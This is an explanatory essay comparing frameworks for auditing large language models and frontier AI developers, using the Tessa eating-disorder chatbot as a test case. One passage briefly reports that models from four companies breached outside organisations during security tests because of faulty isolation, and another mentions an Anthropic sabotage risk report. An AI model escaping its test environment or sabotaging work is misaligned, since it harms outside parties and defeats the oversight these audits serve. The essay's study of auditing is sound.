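An early attempt to divide up the work came from Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*. They proposed three kinds of audit:

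- **Governance audits** examine the developer's organisation. The auditor reviews how the company manages quality and risk, creates a record of how it built the model, and maps who is responsible for what.
- **Model audits** examine the model before anyone adapts it for a product. The auditor tests characteristics that are likely to carry over into products, such as performance, robustness to unexpected input, how easily someone could extract private training data, and truthfulness.
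- **Application audits** examine a product built on the model. The auditor checks that its purpose is legal and consistent with what the developer intended, then studies its effects on users, other groups and the environment, both before and after release.

The auditors pass their results to one another. Under this scheme, the clinic in the previous section might have learned from a model audit that its transcription software would mistranscribe some dialects. If errors still harmed patients, the clinic's records would go back to the developer, and the governance auditor would check that the developer had a process for using them.

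Mökander and colleagues deliberately left some harms out of the model audit. They argued that unjust discrimination depends on context and local law, so an auditor can say little about it without knowing the product. Even truthfulness is hard to judge without a specific use in mind. They suggested TruthfulQA as one benchmark. It has 817 questions across 38 subjects, including health, but they warned that a high score doesn't guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field. An auditor therefore could not have relied on TruthfulQA to clear Tessa.

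An ethical matrix therefore belongs in the application audit, where the auditor considers particular groups of people and may interview them. But Mökander and colleagues wanted to require governance and model audits for every developer, and to use application audits more selectively. This is practical because there are far more products than developers, but it also means that companies can most easily avoid the only audit likely to involve the people affected.

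### Studying people as well as the model

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different set of layers in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They argued that developers should evaluate a model's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on larger systems such as the economy. They borrowed from safety engineering the idea that a complex system can be dangerous even if each part passes its own test.

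Misinformation is their main example. An evaluator can count how often a model makes false statements, but a false statement misleads someone only if that person believes it, which may depend on the product's design and on who is using it. The wider damage depends on whether people still have news sources they trust. For Tessa, an evaluator would have measured how often it gave diet advice, whether people with eating disorders acted on that advice, and whether those who needed support from a person still found it after the helpline closed.

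This approach keeps part of the matrix's rows, because Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to compare how well a system works for different groups of users. It also covers harms that don't fall on any particular stakeholder, such as damage to an election. But it gives stakeholders no way to add their own concerns, and its six areas of harm came from earlier research.

Evaluators had mostly studied models' capabilities. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found few that studied how people interacted with a model or how it affected society. About 75 per cent of the evaluations covered only text. Many of the 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups dealt with gender or skin colour, while religion, disability, age and social class got much less attention.

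In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined the reports that accompanied 186 model releases between 2018 and 2025, along with 248 later sources, most of them studies by outsiders. They scored each on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no mention of the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results, and 3 enough detail to understand how they were obtained.

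Developers averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders. Part of this gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic, so every study they included had evaluated something, whereas a developer scored 0 for each topic it left out. But the developers' low average is informative on its own.

Developers have also become less open about some topics. For environmental costs, the average fell from 2.25 for the four sampled models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Different companies released models in those two quarters, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest. The overall trend for bias is less clear, because the average rose from 0.32 to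 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another thought companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact to avoid looking bad.

Developers reported least often on the labour behind their models, covering it in only 15 of the 186 release reports. Outsiders can't supply this information, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

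The ethical matrix could be used to assess how a general-purpose model is made, but this opportunity has been missed. A developer cannot list everyone who will be affected by the use of its model, but it can list many of the people affected by making it, including workers who label data, moderators who read disturbing content, and people who live near the data centres. These groups do not depend on how the model is later used, so the developer could interview all of them before release. The result would be an ordinary matrix with a fairly complete set of rows, though it would not cover future uses.

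### Starting from severe harms

Developers of frontier models often start with a severe harm, such as a large cyberattack, and work backwards to how their model could contribute to it. They do this because potential attackers won't agree to be interviewed. Developers can test whether the model is able to find and exploit weaknesses in software without knowing who might attack a hospital or which hospital is at risk.

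The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out a version of this process. According to the European Commission, the Code is a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the chapter's drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model in a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*.

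CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process in the safety chapter. Before releasing a model or making a significant update, a developer must:

1. Identify the systemic risks, roughly the large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause.
2. Analyse how likely and how severe each one is.
3. Decide whether the level of risk is acceptable.
4. If it is not, reduce the risk and repeat the process until every risk is acceptable.

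METR (2025), which tests frontier models, wrote a sample safety framework, based mainly on the Code, for an imaginary developer. The framework also starts with catastrophic risks, then covers identifying them, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them.

The second step resembles the way ORCAA chooses its colours, which also depends on likelihood and severity, but ORCAA makes a separate judgement for each group of people. A developer following the Code judges each risk, and could complete all four steps without finding out whether one group bears most of it.

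In the first recital of *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies that sign the Code recognise that they should take into account relevant actors, "such as stakeholders likely to be affected by the model". The recital states a principle and treats everyone affected as one group. A developer could think it had satisfied the principle by meeting a few charities, or could interview hundreds of people. Article 27 of the AI Act is more specific and requires certain organisations that use high-risk AI to identify the categories of people affected.

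Separate rows for each stakeholder group matter most when a safeguard itself harms some of those groups. Weidinger and colleagues point out that filters for toxic language can disproportionately remove content from some groups. Mökander and colleagues warn that making a model less toxic can suppress writing by or about marginalised people.

A filter's average error rate can be low even when its error rate for one group is high. Suppose a developer adds an abuse filter that wrongly blocks about 2 per cent of harmless messages, and 5 per cent of harmless messages are in a dialect that the filter often mistakes for abuse. If the filter blocks 12 per cent of those messages and 1.5 per cent of the rest, people who write in the dialect are eight times as likely to have a harmless message blocked.

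Developers could find such problems by drawing up a matrix for each major safeguard. A safeguard such as a filter has a much narrower purpose than the model, so its stakeholders are easier to list. They include the people it protects, the people it wrongly blocks, and the moderators who handle appeals. Developers would still have to look for unexpected groups, but they could begin with those whose messages the filter blocks most often.

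### Auditing the whole company

Companies that assess their own models have reasons to be lenient, so some researchers want outsiders to check the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors with access to confidential information examine each frontier developer as a whole. They cite the layered audits of 2023 among the work they built on.

They mainly argue that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company, which they call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might approve a developer's best-known product while the company uses a riskier version internally. A developer might also change a filter or give the model access to a new tool, which would make last month's audit out of date.

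HireVue's press release about ORCAA's audit could have led readers to make the same mistake. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope and how much confidence readers should have in it, which would have made the press release harder to defend.

They propose four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks | Tests one system, with some confidential information |
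| 2 | Months | Also examines the company's practices and internal documents, and interviews staff |
| 3 | Years | Has full access to the models and can investigate any concern |
| 4 | Continuous | Can detect deliberate deception by the company |

Level 1 is the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues cite METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report as one of the first examples. They recommend level 2 as the next goal for leading companies and say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

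An audit of this kind could catch dangers that don't involve customers. In last summer's security tests, models from four companies breached outside organisations. The tests took place before anyone had bought the models or, in some cases, had no connection to a product, so a matrix for a product would have missed the danger. An auditor who examined how the company ran its tests might have found the faulty isolation.

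Brundage and colleagues group the risks into four categories and compare how well existing rules cover them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws on frontier models.

| Risk | Companies' own policies | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Unintended behaviour by the AI | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Theft of or tampering with models and data | Full | Full | Full |
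| Emergent social phenomena | Partial | None | Partial |

The last category, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, psychosis that AI brings on or worsens, and help with self-harm, has the weakest coverage. Interviews would probably be most useful here because, unlike future victims of an epidemic, people who have become dependent on a chatbot know a great deal about how it happened, and their parents or therapists may too. Developers who rely on lists of catastrophic risks are therefore neglecting the harms that a matrix is best suited to finding.

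Company audits might not correct this. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders bear the consequences of frontier AI and have little ability to scrutinise it, but the level 2 interviews they describe are with company staff. Auditors would check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry standards. If a concern appears in none of these, people outside the company have no obvious chance to raise it.

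Brundage and colleagues tested their four categories against the 300 most recent entries in a database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did no serious harm. This is some evidence that the categories are broad enough, but an incident database over-represents sudden, visible failures. Brundage and colleagues leave out structural risks, such as people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI, and such a change would be unlikely to appear as an incident.

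### Asking the public

Members of the public can help assess a general-purpose model if researchers first ask them to think of a use for it. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried this with 295 people in the United States in *Particip-AI*. They wanted something in between the tasks that most earlier projects had set, which were either judging a model's individual answers or suggesting broad principles.

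They described two imaginary technologies. The first resembled the chatbots of the time, and the second was an expert system that might exist in five to ten years. Each participant went through four steps:

1. List tasks that the technology could help with or take over, and pick the one it would change most.
2. Describe the benefits of using AI for that task, the harm if it failed and the harm if someone misused it. For each, name the groups most affected and rate the size of the effect.
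3. Do the same for a world in which nobody developed that use of AI.
4. Decide whether anyone should develop it.

The second step produces something close to a small ethical matrix, with groups, concerns and a rating. It would also suit the high-school teacher in the previous section, who could choose tutoring and answer from experience.

Participants raised harms that experts' lists had tended to neglect, such as growing distrust of institutions, and called for rules to protect mental health. They were most interested in uses that would improve everyday life or society, whereas Mun and colleagues thought developers concentrated on business.

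The third step addresses the objection that ORCAA's matrix has no obvious place for the option of not building a system. Participants' verdicts were more closely related to their ratings of a world without the AI than to their ratings of a world with it. This suggests that an auditor who never describes the alternative leaves out something people care about. The order of the questions may have exaggerated the result, since the questions about not developing the AI came just before the verdict.

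Mun and colleagues recruited equal numbers from ten groups defined by ethnicity and age. This was a good way to find a wide range of concerns, but it made the sample unrepresentative of the country. About 86 per cent of participants thought the first technology should exist, and the national figure could be quite different. All participants came from an online survey platform, so people without internet access were excluded.

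The researchers analysed about a quarter of the written answers themselves and used GPT-4 for the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with the researchers was between 0.77 and 0.87 when identifying the groups that participants had named, and between 0.51 and 0.67 when sorting the harms and benefits. The survey's results are therefore more reliable on which groups participants named than on which kinds of harms and benefits they described.

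Participants can also name a group without anyone consulting it. A participant who wrote that AI therapy could hurt teenagers was guessing what teenagers would experience, much as ORCAA guessed what Tessa's visitors would experience. A developer could partly make up for this by using the survey to decide whom to interview next. The technologies in the study were imaginary, so nobody had to respond to the answers.

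### Who would have caught Tessa's advice?

The table compares the approaches on the four jobs of a matrix.

| Approach | Affected people identified | Who raises concerns | Who sets priorities | Tests and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA's product audit | Groups affected by one use | Representatives of each group | Auditor | Red teaming, benchmarks and limits |
| Mökander and colleagues' three audits | Mainly in the application audit | Auditor, sometimes users | Auditor and developer | Model tests, then monitoring of products |
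| Weidinger and colleagues' layers | Groups of users, and society | Researchers | Evaluator | Model tests, experiments and field studies |
| EU Code | Affected stakeholders in general | Developer | Developer | Reduce each risk until it is acceptable |
| Brundage and colleagues' company audit | No separate groups | Auditor and staff | Auditor | Check claims and recommend changes |
| Mun and colleagues' survey | Groups that participants name | Participants | Participants | None |

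Tessa is a useful case for comparing these approaches because its failure is known, although hindsight makes any failure look easy to prevent. A developer working from a list of catastrophic risks would have had little reason to test advice about calories. A model auditor might have found that the underlying model sometimes gave poor health advice, but would not have known that a charity planned to offer the model to people with eating disorders.

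A company auditor who followed Brundage and colleagues might have checked for assistance with self-harm, which could include some dangerous diet advice. But the auditor would have been examining a frontier developer, whereas X2AI had customised Tessa for the charity. Participants in a public survey might have thought of mental health chatbots, and a few might have mentioned eating disorders, but the charity would have seen their answers only if someone there had looked for them.

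An application audit had the best chance of catching the problem, with or without a matrix, if the auditor asked how the advice would affect visitors who were already ill. The charity knew who those visitors were, and its helpline workers had spoken to them for years. It could have asked those workers to try to make Tessa fail before it laid them off.
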